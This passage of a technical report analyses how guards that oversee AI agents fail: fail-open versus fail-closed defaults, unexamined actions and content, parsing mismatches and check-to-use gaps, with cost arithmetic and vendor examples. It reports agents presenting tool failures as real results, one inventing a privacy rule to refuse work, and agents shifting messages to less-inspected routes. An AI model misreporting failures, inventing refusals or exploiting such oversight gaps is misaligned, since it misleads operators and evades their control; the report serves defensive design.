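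### Failures that look like real results

Sometimes a tool fails but returns a well-formed response with nothing useful in it. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) made 12 simulated business tools fail this way, returning an empty list, a missing value, an unknown error code or a fragment of a record, always with a success code. In 396 valid runs with four models, the agents presented the failure as a genuine result 56.6% of the time, for example by telling the user that no data existed for a customer. They acknowledged a technical problem in 43.2% of runs.

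In one run, an agent invented a rule that prevented it from answering. This became more common when Singh added a standard sentence about privacy and data security to the instructions, occurring in 15 of 380 runs. To an operator, a broken tool would then look like a deliberate refusal.

All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Parts of the test are also harsh, because a failed database returns the same empty list as a working one with no matching records. No agent can tell these cases apart from the response alone, so the tool has to report the error.

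The same confusion could affect a guard. Suppose an agent asks the server who has recently worked on the old branches, and the lookup fails but returns an empty list. The agent concludes that nobody uses the branches and proposes deleting them. A guard that relies on the same lookup would probably approve the deletion.

### Keeping errors separate and testing for them

The Gemini CLI problem would not arise if the component could report "no verdict". A guard can return allow, block, or an error with its cause. Each component passes the error on unchanged, and one piece of code at the end of the chain applies the default. The designer can then see and change the default in one place. Weng and colleagues similarly advise developers of agent frameworks to have their parsers report a failure instead of falling back on free text.

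Designers can also make unreadable answers rarer by requesting replies in a fixed format that a program can verify. Weng and colleagues found only 59 instances of this technique in the 40 systems, compared with 479 instances of code for handling errors or retrying after them.

Microsoft's policy engine denies the action after any unexpected error, which goes further than returning a separate error result. Microsoft says that an adversary who could trigger errors could otherwise bypass every control. Whether failing closed is worth the interruptions depends on what the agent does and how often its guard fails.

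Logs should also distinguish approvals from timeouts. If a harness records an action that ran after a timeout as "allowed", nobody can later find out how often actions ran without a verdict from the guard. DefenseClaw writes bad responses from its gateway to a separate log. OpenAI advises developers whose agents carry out sensitive cybersecurity work to keep audit logs and to fail closed when review is unavailable.

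Failures are hard to count because one command can trigger several reviews. Codex originally identified each review by its tool call. According to Vaughan, that didn't work when a single shell command triggered several reviews, or when a review concerned a network connection and had no tool call. Since April 2026, each review has had its own identifier, with one event when it starts and another when it ends. An operator can match these events to look for reviews that never finished or finished without a verdict.

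A useful log entry would contain the type of failure, how long the guard took, the kind of action and whether the action ran. The times show how close the guard usually comes to its deadline. Recording the kind of action can reveal a pattern that a total would hide, such as timeouts that occur almost entirely on deletions.

Repeated review failures also need their own limit. OpenAI's cap on retries in Codex counts only denials, so an agent whose reviews keep timing out may never reach it and can keep trying, although the actions don't run.

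Anthropic describes making a hook fail on purpose by configuring one whose script doesn't exist, then asking Claude to run a harmless command that lists files. With `onFailure` set to "block", Claude Code stops the command and gives the reason. Without the setting, the command runs.

A complete test would cover each of the four failures with a harmless action that leaves a visible trace, such as creating an empty file:

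| Failure | How to cause it | Detail worth including |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | Switch off the guard's service | A server error code as well as no response at all |
| No answer in time | Delay the answer past the deadline | A refusal that arrives just after the deadline |
| Unreadable answer | Replace the answer with an empty or malformed one | A clear refusal in the wrong format |
| Crash | Remove the checking script or make it raise an error | A crash after the guard has reached a verdict |

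Singh's method suits the third row because it replaces a tool's response just before the agent receives it and needs no access to the model. The tester should also include a normal denial, because testing only failures would not have revealed that Skyvern was ignoring its own policy engine.

The test has to run on the whole chain, because the two strict components in Gemini CLI would each pass a test on their own, since each blocks the call when it receives an error. The test also has to run on every operating system in use and again after software updates, or nobody would notice the effect of installing Git on a Windows machine.

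Ordinary tests may miss these weaknesses. Weng and colleagues could run the developers' existing tests for 19 of the weaknesses they had patched, and every test passed. They had presumably also passed before the patches.

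## Whether to allow or block when the guard fails

Testing can show which default a harness applies when its guard fails, but not which one it should apply. Failing closed blocks the action, which protects against harm but can lose work, while failing open lets the work continue without that protection. The better choice depends on how harmful the actions could be, how disruptive an interruption would be, and whether anyone can influence when the guard fails.

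### The case for failing closed

When the guard is down, a blocked action can usually run later, but an allowed one may do something irreversible, such as sending an email or deleting the production database.

Failing closed also makes the failure visible. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that people notice wrongful refusals faster than wrongful permissions, and this applies to a whole guard as well as to a single decision. When a guard fails open, work continues, so the organisation may go unprotected for weeks. A guard that fails closed and often breaks will annoy people until someone makes it reliable. Cisco similarly justifies its stricter setting for bad responses by saying that operators can't ignore the resulting blocks.

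If the default is to block when the guard fails, making it fail doesn't get a harmful action through, so the developer doesn't need to know how often failures coincide with harmful actions.

Strict controls may increase the amount of useful work that agents do. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that a guarded agent should be compared with one that a company would actually deploy. If a bank won't give an unguarded agent access to its payment system, that agent does no work there. This is plausible for regulated industries, but Tallam proposes a way to measure the effect without reporting any measurements.

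### The case for failing open

Blocking can do harm too. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a strict default but lists delayed medical care, denied service and downtime among the possible harms of that default. The guard may also fail when an agent is halfway through a job. If the agent has taken a website offline to move the data, blocking the command that brings the site back prolongs the outage.

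If a thousand agents share a guard that blocks actions when it fails, an outage stops all of them, even though nearly everything they were about to do was harmless. The people or agents who would repair the guard may also be blocked if their repairs need its approval.

Users may disable a guard that blocks all actions when it fails. People who tire of permission prompts often switch them off, and an hour-long halt to all work gives them a stronger reason to do the same to the guard. Someone with a deadline may turn it off during an outage and forget to turn it back on. A guard that allows actions during an hour-long outage still protects its users for the rest of the week, unlike one left disabled.

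People also find ways around security systems that they can't disable. After an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for Cloudflare's customers. They included who had approved emergency routing changes, whether staff had moved work to personal devices, and whether anyone had set up services "just for now". These questions don't show how common such workarounds were.

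Finally, under a strict default, anyone who can make the guard fail can also stop all the work that depends on it. Overloading a guard may be much easier than fooling it, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the agents are doing. Tallam's design fails closed by default. Its limits on request rates give some protection against denial-of-service attacks, but it otherwise treats them as out of scope, so a company that adopted the design would have to deal with them separately.

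### What an outage costs

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, and the guard is down for 1,000 of them. One action in 10,000 is harmful and costs $50,000 if it runs. The guard catches 90% of harmful actions when it works, and each action blocked during the outage costs $2 in delay. The agents resubmit blocked actions later, so the guard misses its usual 10% under either default. These numbers are invented.

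On average, 0.1 of the 1,000 actions are harmful. Failing open lets through the 90% that the guard would have caught, at an expected cost of

1,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $4,500.

Failing closed costs 1,000 × $2 = $2,000, so it is the better choice. But if only one action in 100,000 is harmful, failing open costs $450, while failing closed still costs $2,000.

In general, let p be the probability that an action is harmful, q the share of harmful actions that the guard catches, H the cost of a harmful action and c the cost of a block. Failing closed is cheaper when

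pqH > c.

Here, allowing and blocking by default are equally bad when one action in 22,500 is harmful. Few developers know their rate of harmful actions precisely enough to be sure whether it is above or below this level.

The length of the outage doesn't appear in the formula because the harm from allowing actions and the harm from blocking them both grow in proportion to it. In practice, c probably rises as an outage continues, because a minute's delay hardly matters but a day's delay may mean a missed deadline.

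With the same numbers, users can cancel the saving from failing closed by switching the guard off. At one harmful action in 10,000, failing closed saves $2,500 during the outage, but every action that runs without a guard adds an expected $4.50 in harm. The saving is gone if frustrated users disable the guard for about 556 out of a million later actions.

### When someone can time the outage

The calculation assumes that harmful actions coincide with the outage only by chance. But an attacker who knows the guard is down can act then. Companies often announce outages on public status pages, and an agent may be able to infer one from its error messages.

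| Harmful actions during the outage | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000, by chance | $4,500 | $2,000 |
| One in 100,000, by chance | $450 | $2,000 |
| One in 100,000 by chance, plus one timed attack | $45,450 | $2,000 |

A single well-timed attack makes failing open more than twenty times as expensive as failing closed, however rare harmful actions are otherwise. When one action in 100,000 is harmful, failing open costs $1,550 less than failing closed, but a 3.4% chance of one timed attack cancels that saving. This chance is hard to estimate from past traffic because it depends on who wants to harm the company and what they can find out.

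An attacker who can cause outages can also do damage when the guard fails closed. Each outage of this size costs $2,000, so 23 of them would cost more than one timed attack on a guard that fails open. That isn't many if outages are easy to cause. A thief would still prefer a guard that fails open, but failing closed would suit someone who only wants to disrupt the company, although the disruption is easier to notice and stop.

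### What hard failure cost Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. It had two large outages in late 2025, both of which began with changes to its security systems and were not caused by attackers.

The first, on 18 November, began with a file listing the traits that Cloudflare's software uses to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The software normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed instead of continuing without scores. Visitors to many websites saw an error page, and most traffic took about three hours to recover. Cloudflare called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

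Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its traffic-handling software at the time. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Among websites on the old version, those that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors, and those that didn't use the scores were unaffected. The old version replaced a missing score with one that looked ordinary, much as Gemini CLI turned errors into approvals, except that here the mistake led to blocking.

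Some of the other failures that day were easier to defend. Cloudflare Access, which checks people's identity before they can use a company's applications, stopped working for most users trying to log in. None of the failed logins reached an application, and people already logged in could continue. Failing open would have removed the identity check. Cloudflare's email filter lost one source of information about senders and kept running with less accurate spam detection, which had no critical effect on customers.

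The second outage, on 5 December, lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. While rolling out protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability, staff switched off an internal tool for testing firewall rules. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, but switching it off triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare (2025) blamed "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" and said it would replace this with fail-open error handling across its critical systems.

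Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a fuller plan. It acknowledged that the software should not have dropped traffic by default when bot detection failed. It also described how the company's security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed to end the outages.

By spring 2026, Cloudflare's policy was less one-sided than its first announcement. If a new configuration is unusable, the software keeps the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If that isn't possible, each component fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Bot detection, for example, fails open. The company also gave staff backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 people took part in a drill.

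An agent's guard could also "fail stale", which means keeping its previous rules or classifier when an update doesn't load. This wouldn't help if the harness had lost its connection to the guard.

The outages are good evidence that hard failure in a security component can do a lot of damage, although the post-mortems don't estimate the losses. They are weaker evidence that an agent's guard should fail open. A bot score is a fairly mild safeguard, and some customers don't use it. A guard that prevents an agent from deleting a database is more like Access. Also, neither outage involved an adversary, and Cloudflare's business depends on keeping websites available.

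### What the standards say

NIST, the US standards agency, favours failing closed in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. Under its principle of secure failure, a component should fail in a state that "denies rather than grants access". Like Saltzer and Schroeder, NIST also recommends refusing access unless there is a reason to grant it. It adds that the conditions for granting a request in a large system are often simpler and more complete than a list of reasons to refuse one. During an outage, listing a few actions that may still run should likewise be easier than listing every dangerous one.

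The catalogue also leaves room for judgement, since another of its principles is that security measures should not cost more than the damage they could prevent. Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* reproduces a control under which an organisation chooses, based on its mission and business needs, the state its systems should fail into. The control is meant to protect availability as well as confidentiality and integrity.

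NIST advises that a system that needs an outside connection to stay trustworthy is vulnerable to anything that breaks the connection. This applies to guards that run as a remote service. A backup guard can help, but NIST warns that similar protective mechanisms may add little security because an attacker can defeat them one after another. A second copy of the same classifier would keep work going if the first server crashed, but the same inputs would probably fool both copies.

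The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a widely used list of the main security risks in web applications. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists the category "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". According to Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, this category was new in the release candidate, where it ranked tenth and covered 24 types of weakness, including failing open. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) repeats advice that a program that hits an error partway through a transaction should fail closed by undoing the whole transaction. For an agent that has taken a website offline, this would mean restoring the site as well as refusing the next command.

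### Different defaults for different actions

In the cost example, all 1,000 actions were equally dangerous. Suppose instead that 50 of them, such as payments and deletions on shared servers, account for 95% of the expected harm. Blocking only those 50 costs $100 in delay, and letting the other 950 run costs $225 in expected harm. The total is $325, compared with $2,000 for blocking everything and $4,500 for blocking nothing.

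In Tallam's five-plane architecture, a reasoning plane decides whether an agent may act, and four other planes enforce the decision using the company's existing controls on networks, identities, computers and data. The system normally blocks an action if any required control fails. For a low-stakes action, however, the policy may let some controls report after the action has gone ahead, and the system undoes the action if one of them has failed.

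This works only for actions that the system can undo. Tallam therefore has policy authors classify each action as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible. An irreversible action, such as sending an email, needs explicit authorisation in the policy. Even a reversible action may be hard to undo if another agent has built on the result.

Cisco instead varies its recommendations by type of deployment. For instance, it advises failing open on developers' laptops and on machines that build software. This is simpler, but an agent on a laptop may have access to a production server, so where an agent runs is only a rough guide to the damage it could do.

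If an attacker might be involved, the designer should classify actions by the worst harm they could do rather than by their average harm, because the attacker will choose from whatever actions are still allowed. The classification also has to work when the guard is down, which suggests a fixed list. Shell commands are hard to list because their text often doesn't show what they will do. The system should block anything the list doesn't clearly cover.

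Guards that combine several checks need a rule for when only one of them fails. Zabolotnii criticises an example in a vendor's documentation that gives three risk estimates weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and quarantines a message if the weighted total reaches 0.6. If the check with the largest weight fails and the program counts its result as zero, the other two can add up to at most 0.55, so the system would never quarantine anything. Zabolotnii proposes instead that every mandatory check must pass, and that an unknown result counts as a failure.

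### Holding an action until the guard recovers

A harness can also defer an action, holding it for a limited time instead of running or refusing it. In Tallam's design, a deferral has a condition, such as the completion of a security check, and a deadline. If the deadline passes first, the system reconsiders the action, often by pausing the agent or asking someone with more authority. A pause, by contrast, can have a timeout after which the agent resumes, so using such a pause to handle a failed check could make the system fail open.

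Deferral therefore only postpones the choice of a default. Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract is a set of rules for what an agent may do as the evidence changes. Under these rules, after a check fails or returns no result, the agent may get a limited number of attempts to repeat the step or use another component. Once those run out, it can only escalate, defer or stop. If a required reviewer isn't available in time, the action is never approved automatically.

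The system has to be in a safe state while it waits. Zabolotnii gives the example of an agent preparing a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines. The system refreshes the list, then asks a clinician to review the order, which the agent can't place in the meantime. Leaving an order unplaced for a few minutes is usually harmless, but doing nothing isn't safe for a moving robot or a website halfway through a migration. The designer has to choose the holding state in advance, and the contract requires a named person to be responsible for it.

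Held actions can also overwhelm a guard that has just recovered. After Cloudflare fixed the faulty file in November, a backlog of login attempts and retries made its customer dashboard less available for about 50 minutes. Suppose a guard normally uses 80% of its capacity and is down for ten minutes. When it recovers, the waiting work would take eight minutes at full capacity, but the guard has only 20% of its capacity to spare, so it needs 40 minutes to catch up. New actions may time out in the meantime unless the harness limits how quickly it releases the old ones.

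Both designs are proposals that have had little testing. Tallam tested only the decision-making component, using a simulated agent and simulated controls. The component calculated the agent's permissions correctly in all 5,000 randomly generated cases and typically decided within 20 microseconds. None of the reported tests made a control fail or let a deferral reach its deadline.

Zabolotnii's tests were also synthetic. The contract gave the expected result in all 18 hand-written scenarios, while a version that assumed a reviewer was always available got 16 right. In a later test with 72 attempted actions, the contract agreed with two AI judges every time, but so did a separate program that followed the same policy. Four of the attempts ended with the agent stopping, and none ended with a deferral.

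The contract did worse on 124 cases that another company's AI model had written without seeing the contract's checks. It allowed 35 of the 79 actions that the model had labelled as violations, including some that the checks were designed to ignore. Treating unknown results as failures doesn't help when a check wrongly passes an action. Zabolotnii didn't measure delays or lost work in real use, so we don't know how much of either failing closed would cause.

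## Actions and content the guard does not examine

Blocking by default helps only if the harness detects that the guard returned no verdict. When an action never reaches the guard, or the guard reads only the beginning of it, no error triggers the block and the action runs.

Coverage is the share of actions, or of an action's content, that a guard examines. If an agent runs 60 commands and makes 40 file edits, and the guard checks only commands, the guard covers 60% of the actions. If it reads only the first 10 pages of a 40-page script, it covers a quarter of that script. A log may record "allowed" whether the guard examined an action and found it harmless or nothing examined it.

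If a guard examines a share v of harmful actions, misses a share m of those, and lets every action it doesn't examine run, the share of harmful actions that pass is (1 − v) + vm. In the test by Ji and colleagues of Claude Code's auto mode on vague requests, 142 actions were harmful. The classifier reviewed 91 of them and allowed 64. The other 51 were file edits that it never reviewed. So v was 64%, m was 70%, and 81% of the harmful actions passed, and 36% would have passed even if the classifier had caught every harmful action it reviewed.

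The share of all actions that a guard examines can be very different from v, the share of harmful actions it examines. In OpenAI's snapshot, Codex's reviewer examined 7% of actions, which would be fine if the sandbox made the other 93% harmless. A guard that examined 99% of actions would be useless if all the harmful ones were in the remaining 1%.

### Why guards leave things out

Checking every action takes time. The approving model in Wu and colleagues' Caper system took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision. At that speed, reviewing all 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot one after another would take almost nine hours, while reviewing only the 720 that Codex's reviewer examined would take 38 minutes. Each check by Claude Code's classifier also sends part of the conversation with the proposed action, and Anthropic counts this towards usage on some account types.

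Checking more content can also cause more false alarms. The AISIX AI Gateway, which relays and screens requests between a company's applications and AI models, normally checks every message in a request. But coding agents resend the whole conversation with each request, so one old message that breaks a rule blocks every later request in the session. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, part of the gateway's documentation, a company can limit the check to the latest turn, but the gateway still forwards the older messages to the model.

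Content may also go unexamined to protect privacy. Some of AISIX's checks run inside the gateway, but others send the text to an outside moderation service, and a hospital may not want to share a patient's record with another company to check it for personal data. Caper shows its approver what type of credential a command printed, but never copies the credential itself. The guard cannot read some content at all, such as the encrypted reasoning that some model providers include in their responses. AISIX forwards this reasoning without checking it.

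### Size limits in web application firewalls

Web application firewalls have the same problem. They filter the requests that browsers and other programs send to a website and block those that look like attacks. A request has headers, which describe it, and often a body, which carries content such as a completed form. The firewall from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, inspects at most the first 8 KB of the body for some AWS services. For several others the limit is 16 KB, which the customer can raise to 64 KB. The firewall also can't inspect more than the first 200 headers.

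When the firewall allows a request, AWS forwards all of it, including anything beyond the inspection limit. If the limit is 16 KB and the request body is 40 KB, the website receives 24 KB that no rule has checked.

Each rule that inspects the body has one of three settings for oversized requests. Their effect depends on whether the rule blocks or allows the requests that match it:

| Setting | How the rule treats an oversized request | If the rule blocks matches | If the rule allows matches |
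|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Checks the part within the limit | Blocks it only if that part matches | Allows it if that part matches |
| Match | Counts it as a match without checking | Blocks it | Allows it |
| No match | Counts it as no match without checking | Leaves it to the other rules | Leaves it to the other rules |

The "Match" setting therefore fails closed in a rule that blocks and fails open in a rule that allows. Customers who write a rule in the AWS console must choose a setting. Rules created outside the console, for example by a script, default to "Continue", which leaves the rest of the request unchecked.

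AWS advises customers to block requests that exceed the size limit. For customers who need to accept some large requests, it recommends writing rules that allow only those and placing them before the other rules. The firewall still can't inspect these requests in full. If rules from another supplier handle oversized requests in a way the customer doesn't want, AWS suggests adding a separate rule that blocks the requests before those rules run.

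The 16 KB and 64 KB limits also apply to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, which connects AI agents to tools. An agent can easily exceed the lower limit, since 16 KB is about 400 lines of code. This kind of firewall looks for signs of an attack and doesn't check what the user authorised, so the limit matters less if another guard reads the whole tool call. But that guard will have an input limit too, and its designer must decide what happens to a call that exceeds it.

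### When the guard and the target read the same text differently

A guard can read every byte of an action and still misjudge it if the program that executes it interprets the bytes differently. Suppose an agent asks a backup tool to delete everything older than 03/04/2026. The guard reads the date as 4 March and approves the deletion, but the tool reads it as 3 April and deletes an extra month of backups.

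Designers of network intrusion detection systems, which watch traffic for signs of attack, met this problem in the 1990s. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) pointed out in *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service* that the traffic alone isn't enough to determine what is happening on the machines that receive it.

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, examined a remedy called a traffic normaliser, which sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites ambiguous messages so that the monitor and the target should interpret them the same way. In the backup example, a normaliser would write out the month before either the guard or the tool received the request.

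According to the paper's section on *Normalization Tradeoffs*, a normaliser that removes more ambiguity has to keep track of more information, slows the traffic more, and is more likely to change what the messages do. In the backup example, a normaliser that picks the wrong month would change the message so that the guard and the tool both use a date the agent never meant.

Claude Code makes the agent remove some ambiguities. The classifier blocks a sweeping deletion if the command identifies its target only by a variable whose value the conversation doesn't show. The agent can then retry with the exact path. Claude Code also has a separate check for deletions of important directories, such as the user's home directory. If the shell might interpret a command differently than this check did, and the unchecked part could contain such a deletion, Claude Code asks the user or refuses the command.

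Caper avoids much of the problem by running the command in an isolated copy and reporting the effects. But the report covers only that run, and Wu and colleagues warn that a tool may behave differently in another run if its behaviour depends on time, chance or its surroundings.

### What auto mode passes without its classifier

File reads skip auto mode's classifier because they don't change anything. Anthropic says it also exempts most edits to files in the project because checking them would delay routine coding and because users can review them later through version control.

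Auto mode makes an exception for "protected paths", which include git's directory, the files a shell runs at startup, and Claude Code's settings. Changes to these can affect what runs later or what the agent may do, so they normally go to the classifier.

Later review works well for most source code, which does nothing until someone runs it, but less well for a file that directly controls a live system. Ji and colleagues' test projects contained files that represented the state of such systems, for example a list of stored objects. When the agents couldn't find the usual command for a task, they often edited these files instead. In the tasks that involved cleaning up stored objects, 78 harmful actions got through, 49 of them as edits that the classifier never reviewed. Ji and colleagues stress that the agents used the tool that was available and weren't trying to evade the classifier.

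The test may exaggerate how often this happens, because the researchers chose to put the state files inside the project, but some real projects do have such files, particularly those that manage servers or process data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the related point that reviewing an agent's work at the pull request is useful if merging the code is the step that matters, but comes too late if a command has already exposed a secret or the agent has changed a shared branch.

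Sending the edits to the classifier would have helped only a little. If it had been as accurate on them as on the other actions, it would have blocked about 15 of the 51 harmful edits and 13 of the 42 harmless ones. The overall miss rate would have fallen from 81% to 70%.

In Claude Code's Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once before it runs but doesn't review the calls inside it. That may be enough for a simple program, but if the calls depend on data that the program reads while running, the classifier can't predict exactly what they will be.

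An action that skips the classifier doesn't always run. By default, the classifier doesn't review deletions that Claude Code recognises as aimed at an important directory. In a terminal, Claude Code prompts the user instead and denies the deletion if nobody responds within two minutes.

### What the classifier is not shown

Claude Code doesn't show auto mode's classifier the agent's prose, the tools' outputs, or simple lookups such as file searches. The classifier often doesn't need this material. Anthropic gives the example of a file that contains instructions to send the project's secrets to a web address. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still block the attempt to send the secrets because the user didn't ask for that.

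The classifier doesn't track where information came from. If a user asks an agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. Anthropic accepts this in exchange for better protection against prompt injection. An organisation can restore some of the missing information with a hook that adds a note to a tool's result for the classifier to read. The note could state who owns the job, for example.

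The classifier can also lose a user's instruction. If the user says "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block a push. But it rereads the conversation for every check instead of storing the instruction as a rule, and the message may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to make room. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

Delegation creates a similar problem. When one agent gives a task to another, its instruction replaces the user's message in the second agent's conversation, so the task looks fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task at the handover, when the classifier can still compare it with the user's request. It checks again when the second agent finishes, because something that agent read might have redirected it. If the classifier finds a problem in this second check, the first agent still receives the second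 agent's report, but with a warning.

Other companies let their guards see more. According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewer typically receives relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and can look things up for itself, though it rarely does. The classifier in the code editor Cursor can open files in the workspace. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that whether a command to run a script is safe may depend on the script's contents. Access to the files should help the classifier judge such commands, but it also exposes it to text an attacker may have written.

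### Why Codex's reviewer sees only requests to leave the sandbox

Codex's Auto-review replaces a person who would otherwise approve requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as edits outside the permitted folders or connections to a blocked website. In the default set-up that Trębacz and colleagues describe, Codex can read files, edit those in a specified folder and run local commands, but has no network access. A command that finds a password therefore can't send it anywhere without a request that Auto-review would examine.

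The user's project is inside the sandbox, however. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests, such as a deployment tool secretly overwriting source code, would never reach Auto-review in its default set-up. Such a command could destroy a week of unsaved changes, though a user with a recent backup might lose little.

Cursor's classifier also reviews only a small share of actions, according to Gomes and McPeak, because lists of allowed commands and a sandbox cover many of the others. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, a figure that does not include the actions that skip it.

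### A gateway route that leaves no sign of the gap

The AISIX gateway doesn't screen requests to upload, download, list or delete files. No setting changes this, including one that makes the gateway fail closed. If a company has a rule against sending certain personal data to a model provider, the gateway will enforce it in chat messages but not in uploaded files.

The gateway leaves the fields for screening results empty in its record of a file request, and doesn't note that it skipped the check. The documentation warns that empty fields are not evidence of screening, and advises companies to screen files before they reach the gateway.

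A rule can also cover less than its name suggests. If a company attaches an AISIX rule to a particular model, the rule doesn't check the tool calls that agents make through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. To cover both, the company has to attach the rule more widely or add a second attachment. An unattached rule checks nothing, but this mistake is easier to find because the dashboard labels the rule "Not attached" and the gateway logs a warning.

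Operators could find such gaps more easily if every record showed whether the guard had examined the action in full, in part or not at all. They could then list the routes on which the guard never examined anything and compare them with the routes they thought it covered.

### Closing the gaps

If a guard can't read an action in full, the simplest remedy is to reject it. The AISIX gateway does this with streamed answers from a model. By default, rules with an adjustable limit hold back up to 256 KB of an answer while they check it, and the gateway blocks anything longer. On some routes it also removes pieces of an answer that it can't parse, and it refuses the whole answer if nothing is left to check, even if the company has chosen to fail open. An agent's guard that follows this rule also blocks long but harmless scripts, though the agent can often legitimately do the same work in smaller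 steps that the guard can read.

A guard that rejects unreadable actions still misses actions that are exempt from its review, but the designer can narrow those exemptions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command that starts with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Since a Python program can do almost anything, such a rule removes most of the protection. OpenAI recommends more precise rules, such as one that allows only the command that runs a project's tests.

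Even a precise allow rule can be unsafe if the agent can edit the files the command uses. Lists of dangerous rules also have gaps, and Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that their list of the broad allow rules to suspend in auto mode will inevitably be incomplete.

A designer can also limit the damage that exempt actions can do. A sandbox protects whatever is outside it, but Anthropic warns that a command in Claude Code's sandbox can still delete the user's working directory. Saving a copy of the directory before each command would make the deletion reversible if someone notices it in time.

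The agent itself is not very reliable at noticing harmful changes. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. The agent undid changes in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks. Of the 36 tasks where it never did, 33 ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with Caper, where a separate approver judged the effects before they became permanent.

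Finally, a company can audit a random sample of the exempt actions. There seems to be little published evidence on how well this works for AI agents, but the arithmetic gives a rough idea. If the company audits a share a of exempt actions and k of them are harmful, the chance that the sample contains at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

If an audit randomly samples 1% of actions, the chance that it includes at least one harmful action is 1% when there is only one, about 10% when there are ten and about 95% when there are 300. The chance of detection is lower, because the auditor also has to recognise the harm. A small audit is therefore poor protection against a single well-chosen action, but it can reveal repeated harmful behaviour. Auditing actions before they run can also prevent harm, but this delays the sampled actions.

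Audits also help estimate how often exempt actions are harmful. If an auditor checks 300 at random and finds no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. A 1% rate would mean about 93 harmful actions among the 9,280 unreviewed ones in OpenAI's snapshot. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 actions and find no harm.

The company can use the auditor's time better by sampling risky actions more heavily. It might audit 10% of edits to files that control live systems but only 0.1% of file reads, then estimate the total number of harmful actions in each group by dividing the number found by the sampling rate. Two harmful edits would suggest about 20 in total, and one harmful read would suggest about 1,000. With only one harmful read found, though, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to more than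 5,500.

The audit sample should be unpredictable and include every route. In Liu and Xia's toy experiment, the learned agents moved most of their messages to the route with less inspection. An audit that always skipped file uploads could similarly give agents an incentive to use them.

The auditor also needs detailed records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes Action Coverage Rate, which measures whether relevant actions appear in the log, from Record Fidelity, which measures whether the entries contain enough detail to reconstruct what happened. For example, a log may show that an agent contacted a database but omit the query and the data returned. An auditor who samples that entry can't tell whether the action was harmful, and should count it as not examined.

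## Changes between the check and the action

Even a guard that examines an action in full judges it only as things stand at the time of the check. Suppose an agent asks to run a script that tidies a project's folder. The guard reads the script, finds it harmless and approves it. Before the harness runs the script, another program replaces it with a script of the same name that deletes the folder. The harness finds the script by name, so it runs the replacement.

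The guard's verdict was correct for the file it checked, but a different file ran. A more accurate guard would not have helped, and neither would a strict default, because the harness had an approval.

### The same flaw in older systems

A 1976 report from the US National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST, describes the flaw in shared computers. The operating system kept the details of some requests in memory that the user's programs could change. It verified the details, then read them again when it carried out the request. A user who ran two programs at once could use one to alter the details in between. The report calls this interval a "timing window" and already uses the name "time-of-check to time-of-use".

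Bishop and Dilger analysed this problem for files on Unix systems in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996). The system looks up a file name each time a program uses it, so the name can refer to one file during the check and another afterwards. A file descriptor, the reference a program gets when it opens a file, stays attached to that file.

Bishop and Dilger showed that an attacker needs both an interval between the check and the use and the ability to change the file or its name during that interval. Removing either prevents the attack. In the script example, the harness could run a private copy of what the guard read, or keep scripts in a folder that only trusted programs can change.

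### Why agents widen the gap

An ordinary program may act milliseconds after it checks something. An agent usually has to run a language model in between. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes 5 to 15 seconds per step for a browser agent. If a person has to approve the action, the gap may be much longer, especially if they are away when the request arrives.

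If a file changes at random once an hour on average, the chance that it changes within t hours of the check is 1 − e⁻ᵗ. That is about 0.3% for a ten-second gap between check and action, and 39% for a half-hour gap. These figures don't apply to an attacker who can choose when to make the change.

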